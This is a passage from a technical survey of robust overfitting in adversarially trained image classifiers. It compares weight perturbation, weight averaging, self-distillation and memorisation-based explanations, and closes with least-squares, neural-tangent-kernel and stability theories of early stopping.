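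| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 27.4% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 30.9% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 58.7% | 64.7% | 54.4% | 55.3% |

Weight perturbation without early stopping beat early-stopped PGD training in all six settings, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. None of the five remedies that Rice and colleagues tested beat early stopping on CIFAR-10. Weight perturbation also lowered the best error by 2.6 to 5.8 points, so it does more than prevent the later loss of robustness.

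On the two CIFAR datasets, the rise in robust error after the best checkpoint shrank to less than a point. On SVHN it was still 3.2 points with the ℓ∞ budget. With the ℓ2 budget it was 4.8 points, compared with only 1.8 for plain PGD training. Stutz and colleagues found that robust overfitting returns on CIFAR-10 when the weight perturbation is too small. Early stopping is therefore still worthwhile with this method.

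The gains are smaller under AutoAttack. On a Wide ResNet, weight perturbation cut the best error from 47.4% to 46.0% with PGD training, from 46.9% to 43.8% with TRADES and from 48.9% to 45.8% with MART. With 500,000 extra training images, it cut the error by only 0.5 points.

Wu, Xia and Wang justify the method theoretically with a PAC-Bayes bound, a statistical upper limit on the test error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. The bound is the sum of the training error, the rise in training error under the perturbation, and a term that is constant for a given sample size and perturbation size. The worst perturbation raises the training error at least as much as a random one, so training against it also controls the second term.

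Their own experiments cast doubt on this explanation. If the bound were the reason, training with random perturbations should help too. But random perturbations had to be as large as the weights (γ = 1) to make the loss as flat as adversarial weight perturbation did at γ = 0.005. Up to γ = 0.3 they hardly changed test robustness, and from 0.6 they reduced it because the network could no longer fit its training data. Similarly, adversarial weight perturbation made the loss flattest at γ = 0.02, but training and test robustness were both worse there than at smaller values.

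Flatness alone is not enough, and the benefit seems to come from a perturbation small enough to let the network keep learning. SAM perturbs the weights in a similar way. It was the optimiser that avoided robust overfitting in the Muon experiments, though it did not always give the most robust network.

More recent work uses the same idea for other purposes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied how weight perturbation acts on different layers, and proposes a method called LAP to counter catastrophic overfitting. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), on fine-tuning models that handle both images and text, still describes the link between flatness and robust generalisation as strong.

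### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and updates it after every training step:

$$\bar{w}\leftarrow\tau\,\bar{w}+(1-\tau)\,w$$

Weight averaging does not change training, and the developer uses the averaged weights w̄ only for testing. The usual motivation is that the weights keep moving around a minimum during training, so their average should lie closer to its centre.

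The decay rate τ sets how far back the average reaches. At τ = 0.9975, the highest value that Stutz and colleagues tried, the contribution of any past weights falls to 37% of its initial value after 400 steps, or about one epoch. Rebuffi and colleagues used τ = 0.999 with batches of 512 images, and the same decay took about ten epochs. They trained for more than 130 epochs after the learning rate dropped, so by the end the average consisted almost entirely of overfitted weights. Their averaged network slowly lost robustness after the drop but stayed more robust than the ordinary one.

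Weight averaging delays robust overfitting and makes the choice of checkpoint matter less, but does not remove the need to choose one. In Stutz and colleagues' experiment, the averaged network lost almost as much robustness after its early-stopped checkpoint as the baseline did.

Its final network was also no flatter than the baseline on average (1.28 against 1.21), and its slightly better worst-case flatness is within the variation between training runs. This doesn't fit well with the common explanation that averaging works by finding flatter solutions. Rebuffi and colleagues' other explanation, that the average acts as an ensemble of networks that make different mistakes, fits better with their finding that averaging still helps when extra data has already removed robust overfitting.

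*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses the weight average during single-step training instead of only at the end. It monitors robustness and resets the weights to the average when a check fails. Pulling the weights towards the average at every step, even moderately, ruined training because it also undid useful learning. The paper finds that the training loss is nearly flat along the direction from the robust solution to the collapsed one, so a network can drift into catastrophic overfitting without a noticeable change in that loss.

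### Self-distillation

Distillation trains a network to match the class probabilities of another network, the teacher, as well as the labels. In self-distillation the teacher has the same design as the network it teaches. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined it with weight averaging. AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes their loss as a weighted sum of three parts:

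- the ordinary loss on adversarial examples;
- a penalty for differing from an adversarially trained teacher;
- a penalty for differing from a normally trained teacher.

Unlike the targets in label smoothing, the teachers' probabilities depend on the image. The target for a blurry cat may be 70% cat and 25% dog, whereas label smoothing gives every wrong class an equal share.

Chen and colleagues report that the combination cut robust error by 0.2 to 2.0 points and clean error by 3.7 to 6.7. The reduction in robust error is much smaller than the usual increase from overfitting on CIFAR-10, so the comparison is presumably with early-stopped training. If so, the benefit over early stopping is mostly on clean images, and it requires training two teachers first.

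Researchers disagree about whether combining distillation with weight averaging reliably removes robust overfitting. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) varied the starting epoch and decay rate of the averaging and found that the rise in robust error did not consistently disappear. Chen and colleagues had started averaging at the first drop in the learning rate, exactly when overfitting begins. When Dong, Liu and Shang tuned the distillation settings automatically, they kept the rise close to zero and got a more robust network.

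In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) use a running average of the network's own weights as the teacher instead of a separate network. The training target blends the averaged network's probabilities with the true label, and its share of the target grows during training. They reduce that share when the averaged network predicts the wrong class. For example, if its share is 0.7 and it gives a picture of a dog a 50% probability of "cat" and 30% of "dog", the share falls by the difference, 0.2, to 0.5. The target is then 65% dog and 25% cat.

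They compared this method with weight averaging and weight perturbation, using early stopping throughout. The table gives AutoAttack errors at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.2% | 47.9% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| + weight averaging | 50.1% | 46.0% | 73.7% | 69.8% |
| + weight averaging and perturbation | 49.3% | 45.0% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
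| + self-distillation | 49.6% | 46.8% | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| + all three | 48.8% | 44.7% | 71.5% | 68.4% |

Weight averaging added 1.1 to 1.9 points on top of early stopping, and weight perturbation added another 0.5 to 1.1. Self-distillation alone added more than averaging on the small network but less on the large one, for which Wu, Wang and Chen had not retuned the distillation settings. All three together added 2.4 to 3.6 points.

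Self-distillation reduced robust overfitting but did not remove it. On the ResNet-18, it cut the increase in AutoAttack error after the best checkpoint from 5.6 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3 to 2.6 on CIFAR-100. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, the increase was slightly larger with self-distillation, at 1.3 points instead of 0.9.

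## What the network learns before and after the best checkpoint

Most methods that reduce robust overfitting, such as heavy augmentation and weight perturbation, also stop the network from fitting its training images closely. One explanation is that a network first learns patterns that carry over to new images and then memorises individual training images. The stopping point would then determine how much the final network has memorised. Researchers broadly agree on this outline but disagree about which images cause robust overfitting and why.

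### Memorising labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how much a network can memorise under attack by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Such labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising. With ε = 8/255, TRADES still brought the robust training error of a Wide ResNet close to zero. PGD training failed to converge, even with larger networks and other optimisers, until they cut ε to 1/255.

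TRADES can fit random labels but PGD training can't, because the gradients in PGD training are less stable. A small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, so the gradient of the PGD training loss can jump from one step to the next. TRADES also has a loss on clean images, and its networks memorised those before they began to fit the adversarial ones. When Dong and colleagues added a clean loss to PGD training and phased it out, PGD training could fit random labels too.

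Networks trained with only some of the labels wrong reached their peak test accuracy before they had fitted the wrong labels, so they learned the general patterns first. With correct labels, robust test accuracy rises and falls in a similar way.

Dong and colleagues argue that correct labels can act like wrong ones in adversarial training. The network is trained towards 100% confidence in the labelled class at every point within the budget. Some images lie so close to another class that a network should not be that confident under attack, and it can become so only by memorising them. Two observations fit this hypothesis. Robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, where fewer images come close to another class. Largely the same training images were also hard for two networks trained from different random seeds. The rank correlation between their losses was 0.85, so for about 92% of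 random pairs of images, the same image would have the higher loss in both networks.

Their remedy gives more direct evidence. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average p̂ of the network's predictions for each training image, updates it once per epoch, and penalises sudden departures from it:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

Suppose the average for an image is 40% cat and 60% dog, and the label is "cat". Raising the network's prediction from 40% to 90% cat lowers the cross-entropy by 0.8 but adds a penalty of 15 at the full weight of w = 30. The network therefore stays unsure about hard images, even after the learning rate drops.

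Dong and colleagues compared this method with others that soften or filter the labels, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their best checkpoint is the one with the lowest error on the test set under 10-step PGD. The table gives AutoAttack errors.

| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.3% | 58.2% | 5.9 |
| Label smoothing | 51.0% | 55.6% | 4.6 |
| Co-teaching (two networks filter each other's training images) | 50.4% | 51.5% | 1.1 |
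| Self-adaptive training | 49.8% | 50.3% | 0.5 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.6% | 50.2% | 0.6 |
| Temporal ensembling | 49.4% | 50.4% | 1.0 |

With temporal ensembling, the final network was 1.9 points better than the early-stopped network from PGD training. The rise in error after the best checkpoint also shrank, from 5.4 to 1.0 points on CIFAR-100 and from 8.4 to 0.8 on SVHN. But temporal ensembling lowered the best checkpoint's error as well, by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, so preventing late memorisation cannot be its only effect.

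### Training images with small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, explicitly disagree with Dong and colleagues and attribute robust overfitting to easy images, those with a small loss under attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed images according to this loss. Removing large-loss images at about epoch 100, just before overfitting normally begins, left substantial robust overfitting, but removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated it.

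Some of the images with small loss were already easy before the learning rate dropped, while others reached a small loss only afterwards. Yu and colleagues tested the two groups separately and found that the overfitting came mainly from the second group. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on these images becomes too weak for the network to learn anything useful from them.

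Discarding images shrinks the training set, so they tried to raise the small losses instead. On CIFAR-10, they counted a loss below 1.5 as small, which means that the network gives the correct class a probability above 22%. They raised these losses in two ways:

- Loss scaling multiplies each small loss until it equals 1.5. A loss of 0.3, for example, gets a factor of 5, and so does its gradient.
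- Targeted weight perturbation works like adversarial weight perturbation, but chooses the harmful change to the weights using only the images with small loss.

| Network | Method | PGD error, best | PGD error, final | AutoAttack error, best | AutoAttack error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 47.7% | 55.6% | 52.0% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Loss scaling | 43.1% | 43.1% | 71.9% | 73.1% |
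| ResNet-18 | Targeted perturbation | 41.5% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Wide ResNet (34 layers, width 10) | PGD training | 44.4% | 52.6% | 47.9% | 53.9% |
| Wide ResNet (34 layers, width 10) | Loss scaling | 35.3% | 36.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Wide ResNet (34 layers, width 10) | Targeted perturbation | 37.5% | 38.1% | 45.4% | 45.4% |

Loss scaling nearly removed the rise under both attacks, but the networks did 17 to 20 points worse under AutoAttack than networks trained with PGD and early stopping. Yu and colleagues think this is because loss scaling makes networks sensitive to attacks that rescale the scores. They used loss scaling to test the cause of overfitting, not as a defence.

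Weight perturbation targeted at small-loss images gives better support for the idea that these images cause robust overfitting, although ordinary weight perturbation also prevents most of the overfitting without targeting them. When Yu and colleagues lowered the small losses instead of raising them, robustness got worse. Loss thresholds above 1.5 also hurt, because the network could no longer learn enough.

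Later evidence suggests that the remedies from the two groups work in much the same way, by stopping the network from becoming confident about its training set. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) combined temporal ensembling with targeted perturbation and got no further gain in robustness. With targeted perturbation alone, the network's average confidence in the correct class was only about 40% on training images at epoch 200.

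### The random-label test

In May 2026, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested whether the images that a network cannot learn robustly teach it anything. They sorted the CIFAR-10 training images as follows:

1. Train 60 ResNet-18 networks, ten from different random seeds for each of six methods: PGD training, TRADES and distillation from four different teachers.
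2. Take each network from the epoch with its lowest robust test error.
3. Attack all 50,000 training images with 10-step PGD.
4. Count an image as learnable if all 60 networks classify it correctly, and as unlearnable if all 60 misclassify it.

This gave 21,899 learnable and 5,217 unlearnable images, with 22,884 in neither group. Lee and Chung then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. The network fitted nearly all the shuffled labels, and its robust test curve was indistinguishable from that of a network trained on the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely degraded the test curve.

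The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore did almost nothing to improve the network's predictions on test images, so the network was memorising these labels when it fitted them late in training. The contrast with the learnable images is partly expected, because a wrong label on an easy image contradicts what the network learns from many similar images.

The test does not show that memorising the unlearnable images causes robust overfitting. The curves would also match if these images hardly affected the test error. An early-stopped ResNet-18 misclassifies roughly 40% of its attacked training images, or about 20,000, so most of the images it fits later are outside the unlearnable set.

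Another experiment, by Lee and Chung, comes closer to testing the cause. They replaced up to 20% of the images in a learnable training set with unlearnable ones, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy grew with the share replaced. Having fewer learnable images may explain part of this damage, but using a teacher that was unsure about the unlearnable images, rather than a confident one, largely prevented the damage. Robustness stayed stable with the unsure teacher, even at 20%.

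Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points when the teacher was confident and 0.5 points when it was unsure. The confident teacher was itself more robust, with an AutoAttack error of about 34% compared with 42% for the unsure one, but its students ended training 9.9 points less accurate under AutoAttack. This supports Dong and colleagues' view that training a network to be confident on hard images is harmful.

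### A theory of signal and noise

Lee and Chung also prove that this order of learning occurs in a simplified two-layer network. Each training image consists of a patch with a signal and other patches of random noise. Most images share a signal that the network can represent, but a few have one that it cannot. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the network learns the common signal by step T₀ and memorises noise by step T₁:

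$$T_0\approx\frac{1}{\eta\sigma_0\alpha^3},\qquad T_1\approx\frac{N}{\eta\sigma_0\sigma_n^3d^{3/2}},\qquad \frac{T_1}{T_0}\approx N\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_n\sqrt d}\right)^3$$

Here η is the learning rate, σ₀ the size of the initial weights, α the strength of the signal, σ_n the size of the noise, d the number of values in a patch and N the number of images. After T₀, the learnable images have a small loss and hardly move the weights. The unlearnable images still have a large loss, and the network can reduce it only by fitting their noise. An attacker can then use the memorised noise against new images.

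Stopping between T₀ and T₁ keeps the signal without the noise. Doubling the number of images doubles the ratio, which fits the finding that extra data reduces the need for early stopping. However, the learning rate cancels out, so the theory does not explain why overfitting starts soon after the rate drops. It also assumes that the network cannot represent the second signal, instead of deriving this limit from the network's size.

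### Which images do the harm

Dong and Yu may disagree partly because the loss on hard images changes during training. It is large at the best checkpoint but becomes small once the network has memorised them. Yu and colleagues mainly blame images whose loss became small after the learning-rate drop, so some of these may be the hard images that Dong and colleagues blame. Lee and Chung's networks also misclassified the unlearnable images at the best checkpoint and fitted nearly all of them later.

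The removal experiments conflict. Removing the images with a large loss at epoch 100 did not prevent most of the overfitting, as it should have if the hardest images were the main cause. But co-teaching, which normally also discards images with a large loss, cut the rise to 1.1 points in Dong and colleagues' comparison. One difference is that co-teaching keeps changing its selection, while Yu and colleagues removed images within chosen loss ranges. Following the same images through a single run, and removing them by group, would help settle the question.

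### Features shared between classes

Lee and Chung found that 10.2% of test images lost their robustness between the best and last checkpoints of PGD-trained ResNet-18 networks, while 3.3% gained it. As in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the last checkpoint still classified nearly all of the images that lost robustness (more than 95%) correctly when they were not attacked.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes the fall in robust accuracy after the best checkpoint to the network relying less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps to distinguish a car from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck". Early in training, when the training loss is large, the benefit outweighs this drawback. Later, the network can reduce its training loss further by relying on features that belong to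 only one class, such as the shape of a car's roof.

The paper measures this from the network's last layer. For each class, it multiplies each feature's value by its weight for that class and averages the product over attacked test images of the class. The cosine similarity between two classes' lists of contributions shows how much they rely on the same features. If roof, wheels and cargo bed contribute (3, 2, 0) to "car" and (0, 2, 3) to "truck", the similarity is 4/13, or 0.31. Reducing the wheels' contribution to 0.5 for both classes lowers the similarity to 0.03. The paper adds up the positive similarities between different classes.

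| Training budget | Similarity at epoch 10 | Similarity at best checkpoint | Similarity at last checkpoint | Robust error, best | Robust error, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 52.2% | 57.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 68.7% | 71.9% |

In every run, the similarity rose until the best checkpoint and then fell well below its value at epoch 10. It was also lower at the last checkpoint than at the best one on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget, and in a small vision transformer. With distillation, which reduces robust overfitting, the similarity hardly fell. After catastrophic overfitting, it dropped to 2.1.

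These are correlations, because the experiments did not add or remove shared features while holding everything else fixed. Memorisation might lower the similarity by changing the last layer, without that drop causing the loss of robustness.

A simplified three-class model in the paper explains why a larger budget should worsen the problem. Each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one, all with mean μ and standard deviation σ where present. The weights are w₁ on the classes' own features and w₂ on the shared ones. Working out the expected margin over the closest wrong class under attack gives

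$$w_1(\mu-2\varepsilon)+w_2\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}-2\varepsilon\Big)$$

The extra term σ/√π appears because the closest wrong class is the one the shared features happen to help least against. Training sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds μ/2 − σ/(2√π), but keeps w₁ positive until ε reaches μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.36 and 0.5. Yet for a given w₁, raising w₂ up to w₁ always makes the classifier more robust. Label smoothing raises the limit for shared features.

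A network trained at 2/255 kept nearly all its shared features, and networks lost more of them as the budget rose to 8/255. Above 8/255, the rise in robust error after the best checkpoint shrank, from 5.3 points to 3.2 at 16/255. According to the paper, networks trained at very large budgets learn fewer shared features, so they have fewer to lose. They also have less robustness to lose. For all three networks in the table, the rise in error equalled 10% to 12% of the images classified correctly under attack at the best checkpoint, so overfitting may not ease much in relative terms.

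### An imbalance between attacker and network

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to a shift in the balance between the attacker and the network. At a high learning rate, the weights move too coarsely to fit fine details of the attacked images. After the rate drops, the network can fit these details much more closely, but the attacker's budget stays the same. The network then memorises non-robust features, which help predict the labels of training images but which an attacker can exploit on new ones.

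This explains why the best checkpoint usually comes soon after the learning rate drops. It also fits Rice and colleagues' SVHN run, which overfitted at its low starting learning rate. Wang, Li and colleagues report that restoring the balance between the network and the attack, by limiting how well the network can fit or by strengthening the attack, prevents overfitting even in very long runs.

The effect of the attack budget is harder to explain. A stronger attack should restore the balance and so reduce overfitting. Overfitting does ease above 8/255, at least in percentage points, but it gets worse as the budget grows from 2/255 to 8/255, so the balance cannot depend on the budget alone.

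### What the accounts imply for weight decay and capacity

The accounts suggest different effects for the regularisers in earlier sections. Most of these effects are inferred, because the papers mainly test their own remedies.

| Account | More weight decay | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels | Less overfitting if it prevents memorisation | More overfitting, since it can memorise more |
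| Small-loss images | Less overfitting if it keeps losses from becoming small | More overfitting, since more losses become small |
| Unlearnable images | Not part of the theory | Less overfitting, since fewer images are unlearnable |
| Shared features | No change in which features survive | Not part of the model |
| Imbalance | Less overfitting | More overfitting |

In the three-class model, weight decay shrinks w₁ and w₂ by the same factor, so it cannot rescue the shared features.

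Dong and colleagues ran the most direct test of weight decay and memorisation, using TRADES with and without weight decay (λ = 2 × 10⁻⁴). On random labels, weight decay alone left robust training error at 0.5%. Added to cropping and flipping, it raised that error from 13.9% to 30.4%, so the combination made memorisation harder, although Dong and colleagues describe the effect of regularisers as insignificant. With correct labels and the same augmentation, weight decay cut robust test error from 54.6% to 50.8%, while robust training error stayed near 3%. None of the accounts fully explains how weight decay improved robustness while the network still fitted its training set.

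Yu and colleagues used a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁴ throughout and Lee and Chung used 2 × 10⁻⁴, so neither tested how weight decay affects their explanation. Rice and colleagues' sweep only partly fits the memorisation and imbalance accounts, because strong weight decay prevented overfitting but made the network much worse.

Lee and Chung tested part of their prediction about capacity. The number of unlearnable images fell from 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 to 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet of width 10. The number also grew with the perturbation budget, from 38 at 2/255 to 7,865 at 10/255 for the ResNet-18. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with PGD training, AutoAttack error rose by 6.0 points on that Wide ResNet and 5.9 on a ResNet-18. If unlearnable images were the main cause of robust overfitting, the Wide ResNet should have overfit much less than the ResNet-18.

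In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the larger network overfitted slightly less with PGD training but more with TRADES on a short schedule. Overfitting therefore does not simply increase with capacity, contrary to what the imbalance account would suggest. A larger network can learn more images robustly and can also memorise more of the rest, and these experiments do not separate the two effects.

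## Theories of training time and weight penalties

Early stopping recovers several points of robustness that weight decay does not. Classical statistics gives little reason to expect this difference, because stopping early and penalising large weights have nearly the same effect in linear least-squares regression. A theory of robust overfitting therefore has to explain what changes when the model is a deep network under adversarial attack.

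### Least squares

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error. Its path in the limit of very small steps is called gradient flow, and the time t along the path is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Ridge regression instead adds λ‖w‖² to the mean squared error and finds the weights w that minimise the sum.

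The two methods are easiest to compare along the directions in which the features vary independently. Each direction has an eigenvalue s, the variance of the data along it. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, express each method as the fraction of the full least-squares fit that it recovers in a direction:

$$\text{gradient flow: } 1-e^{-ts}\qquad\qquad \text{ridge: } \frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

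They match the two by setting λ = 1/t. At t = 10, and so λ = 0.1, the fractions are:

| Eigenvalue s | Gradient flow | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 90.9% |
| 0.18 | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |

Both methods fit the strong direction almost completely and the weak one hardly at all. Noise causes the largest errors in weak directions, because the data vary too little there to determine the weight precisely. With noise variance σ² and n examples, a full fit at s = 0.01 has a squared error of 100σ²/n from noise alone. Stopping at t = 10 reduces this to 0.9σ²/n, but leaves about 90% of any real signal in that direction unfitted.

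Gradient flow recovers at most 1.3 times as much as ridge, near s = 0.18. Squaring this factor gives the main result of Ali and colleagues, that for any feature matrix and stopping time, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t. If the true weights have no preferred direction and each method uses its best setting, the error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the best errors of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

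### Why the equivalence fails for adversarial training

In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the network trained to the end with the best ℓ2 penalty had a robust error 4.5 to 8.3 points higher than the early-stopped network. At least three assumptions behind the least-squares result do not hold in these experiments.

A deep network learns its features, so the eigenvalues and their directions change as the weights do. Batch normalisation also cancels the scale of most weights, so shrinking them does not shrink the predictions as it does in ridge regression.

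Rice and colleagues' default schedule lowers the learning rate twice. Learning rate times epochs, which measures the training time t, comes to 10 for the first 100 epochs, then 0.5 and 0.05 for the two later stages. The second half of the run therefore extends t by only 5.5%, which in least squares would be like lowering the weight penalty λ by about 5%. Yet almost all of the robust overfitting happens in that half. Gradient flow also leaves out the random differences between batches, which disturb the weights much more at a high learning rate than at a low one.

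The theory in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* has a similar gap. It explains why Muon makes fast progress early on, but it does not cover learning-rate decay, momentum or the limited sample, to which the paper partly attributes late overfitting. The paper recommends using robust validation error to decide when to stop early.

The attack also changes the training set at every step. In a linear model with weights w, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε can increase a prediction error of size e to e + ε‖w‖, so no model with non-zero weights can reach zero training loss. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, point out that adversarial training of this kind acts much like an ℓ2 penalty.

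### Long adversarial training of very wide networks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, kept the squared loss and fixed features but added an attack. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the network's output at x. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops changing during training and the network becomes linear in its weights. Ordinary training then follows the least-squares path. Averaged over random starting weights, the output at time t is

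$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,y$$

where X is the set of training images and y their labels. The argument for adversarial training has five steps:

1. Replace the fixed perturbation budget with a fixed attack duration. The attack follows the gradient of the loss away from each training image, and a separate rate controls its strength. This avoids having to model the edge of the budget in continuous time.
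2. With squared loss, such an attack multiplies the network's error on image i by a factor e^{c_i}, where c_i grows with the strength of the attack and with the output's sensitivity to the input.
3. Doubling an error doubles its gradient. An attacked image therefore has the same effect as an ordinary image for which time runs faster. Its clock reads $\Xi_i(t)=\int_0^t e^{c_i(\tau)}\,d\tau$ instead of t.
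4. Put these clocks in place of t in the formula. The attack affects the output in no other way.
5. Let t grow. Every clock runs on without limit and the exponential term vanishes, which leaves Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹y, the solution that ordinary training reaches.

Suppose two unrelated images each have a kernel value of 1, and the attack doubles the speed at which the network fits the second. At t = 1, the network has fitted 63% of the first label and 86% of the second. At t = 10, it has fitted more than 99.99% of both, so the attack has almost no remaining effect.

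In this theory, adversarial training makes a difference only while the network is still fitting its training set, and stopping in time preserves that difference. The theory gives no formula for the best stopping time, which depends on the kernel and the attack, so a developer would still need validation images to choose it. Fu and Wang's method, Adv-NTK, instead tunes the effective training times directly on held-out images.

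In experiments with 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and PGD attacks at 8/255, a three-layer, infinitely wide network had a robust error of 97.2% after ordinary training and 76.6% with Adv-NTK. A network of the same depth and ordinary width had a robust error of 73.1% after adversarial training. Adv-NTK can therefore produce a good deal of robustness, although all three errors are far above those of a ResNet-18 trained on the full dataset.

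The conclusion depends heavily on the first step of the proof. The modified attack moves an image in proportion to the network's error on it, so unless the attack's rate keeps rising, it weakens as the network fits the clean images. A real attacker always has the full budget. PGD starts from a random point and takes full-sized steps however small the gradient is, and in the linear example the attacker can still raise an error of zero to ε‖w‖. The proof also assumes that the perturbations are small.

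The predicted loss of robustness is much larger than the observed loss. Zimmer and Karame's normally trained network with the usual weight decay had 100% error under a transfer attack, whereas Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet had only 51.4% robust error under PGD at the end of adversarial training. The limit in step 5 is also the same for any number of training images, but in practice adding enough images removed robust overfitting. The analysis leaves out weight decay, cross-entropy and learning-rate drops.

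### Exact fitting without label noise

A model interpolates its training data when it fits them exactly. The classical objection is that such a model fits noise as well as signal. Donhauser and colleagues showed that interpolation can reduce robustness even when every label is correct.

In their regression model, the correct answer is a weighted sum of random features, and the true weight vector has length 1. The attacker may change the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, but only in directions that leave the correct answer unchanged. The estimated weights can be wrong along the true vector or perpendicular to it. Both mistakes contribute equally to clean error, but the attacker can exploit only the perpendicular one.

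Their formulas give the following squared errors for twice as many features as training examples and ε = 0.4:

| Estimate | Along true direction | Perpendicular | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The penalty raises the clean error and lowers the robust error, though the effect is small in this example. Donhauser and colleagues found that the best λ rises with the number of features per example.

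The regression models were trained without attacks because a model with squared loss cannot interpolate under attack, whereas a classifier can, since it only needs the right sign on each attacked example. In simulations of adversarially trained logistic regression with eight features per example, an ℓ2 penalty and early stopping each gave lower clean and robust error than training to the end.

The pattern was the same when the training attack could not cross the true boundary, so the pattern did not depend on noise created by pushing training points across it. Without this restriction, the attack pushed about 8% of the points across at ε = 0.1.

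The proposed explanation for the classifiers is a conjecture, which simulations support. An exact fit needs a safe margin on every training example, so the model spreads its weight over many features. The harm from an ℓ∞ attack grows with the sum of the absolute weights on irrelevant features. A penalised model needs only a good average margin, so it can keep fewer large weights. Flipping some of the training labels also made the unpenalised model more robust, because it could no longer fit every example, but a well-chosen penalty always did better.

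Donhauser and colleagues proved their results for the weight penalty but only simulated early stopping for classifiers. Each method also improves their models, so their work helps explain why adversarial training needs regularisation, but not why early stopping beats weight decay.

### Stability bounds

Stability theory concerns how much a trained model depends on any single training example. If training the same model on two datasets that differ in one example gives similar final weights, the model cannot have memorised much about that example, and the gap between its training and test loss is small.

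For an ordinary loss that is convex and smooth, the distance between the two sets of weights grows at most in proportion to ηT/n, where η is the learning rate, T the number of steps and n the number of examples. A large dataset keeps it small even in long runs. The adversarial loss is not smooth, because its gradient can jump when a different perturbation becomes the worst one. Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, showed that the distance can then grow as

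$$\eta\sqrt{T}+\frac{\eta T}{n}$$

up to constants. The new first term does not shrink as the dataset grows. With 50,000 images, one per step, and 200 epochs, it is about 16 times the second. Xing and colleagues proved that some loss functions do reach this rate, so a better proof could not remove the term in general. They suggest adding random noise to the weights and inputs during training, which makes the loss smoother.

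Their bound does not depend on the perturbation budget, so it is just as large for a negligible attack as for a strong one. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, corrected this. They showed that the gradient of the adversarial loss can jump by at most J = 2L_zε, where L_z measures how quickly the gradient changes with the input. Writing t = ηT as before, their bound on the test loss above the best achievable is

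$$LJt+\frac{2L^2t}{n}+\frac{D^2}{t}+L^2\eta$$

where L limits the slope of the loss and D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The third term falls as training proceeds and the first two rise. The bound is lowest at

$$t^*=\frac{D}{\sqrt{LJ+2L^2/n}}$$

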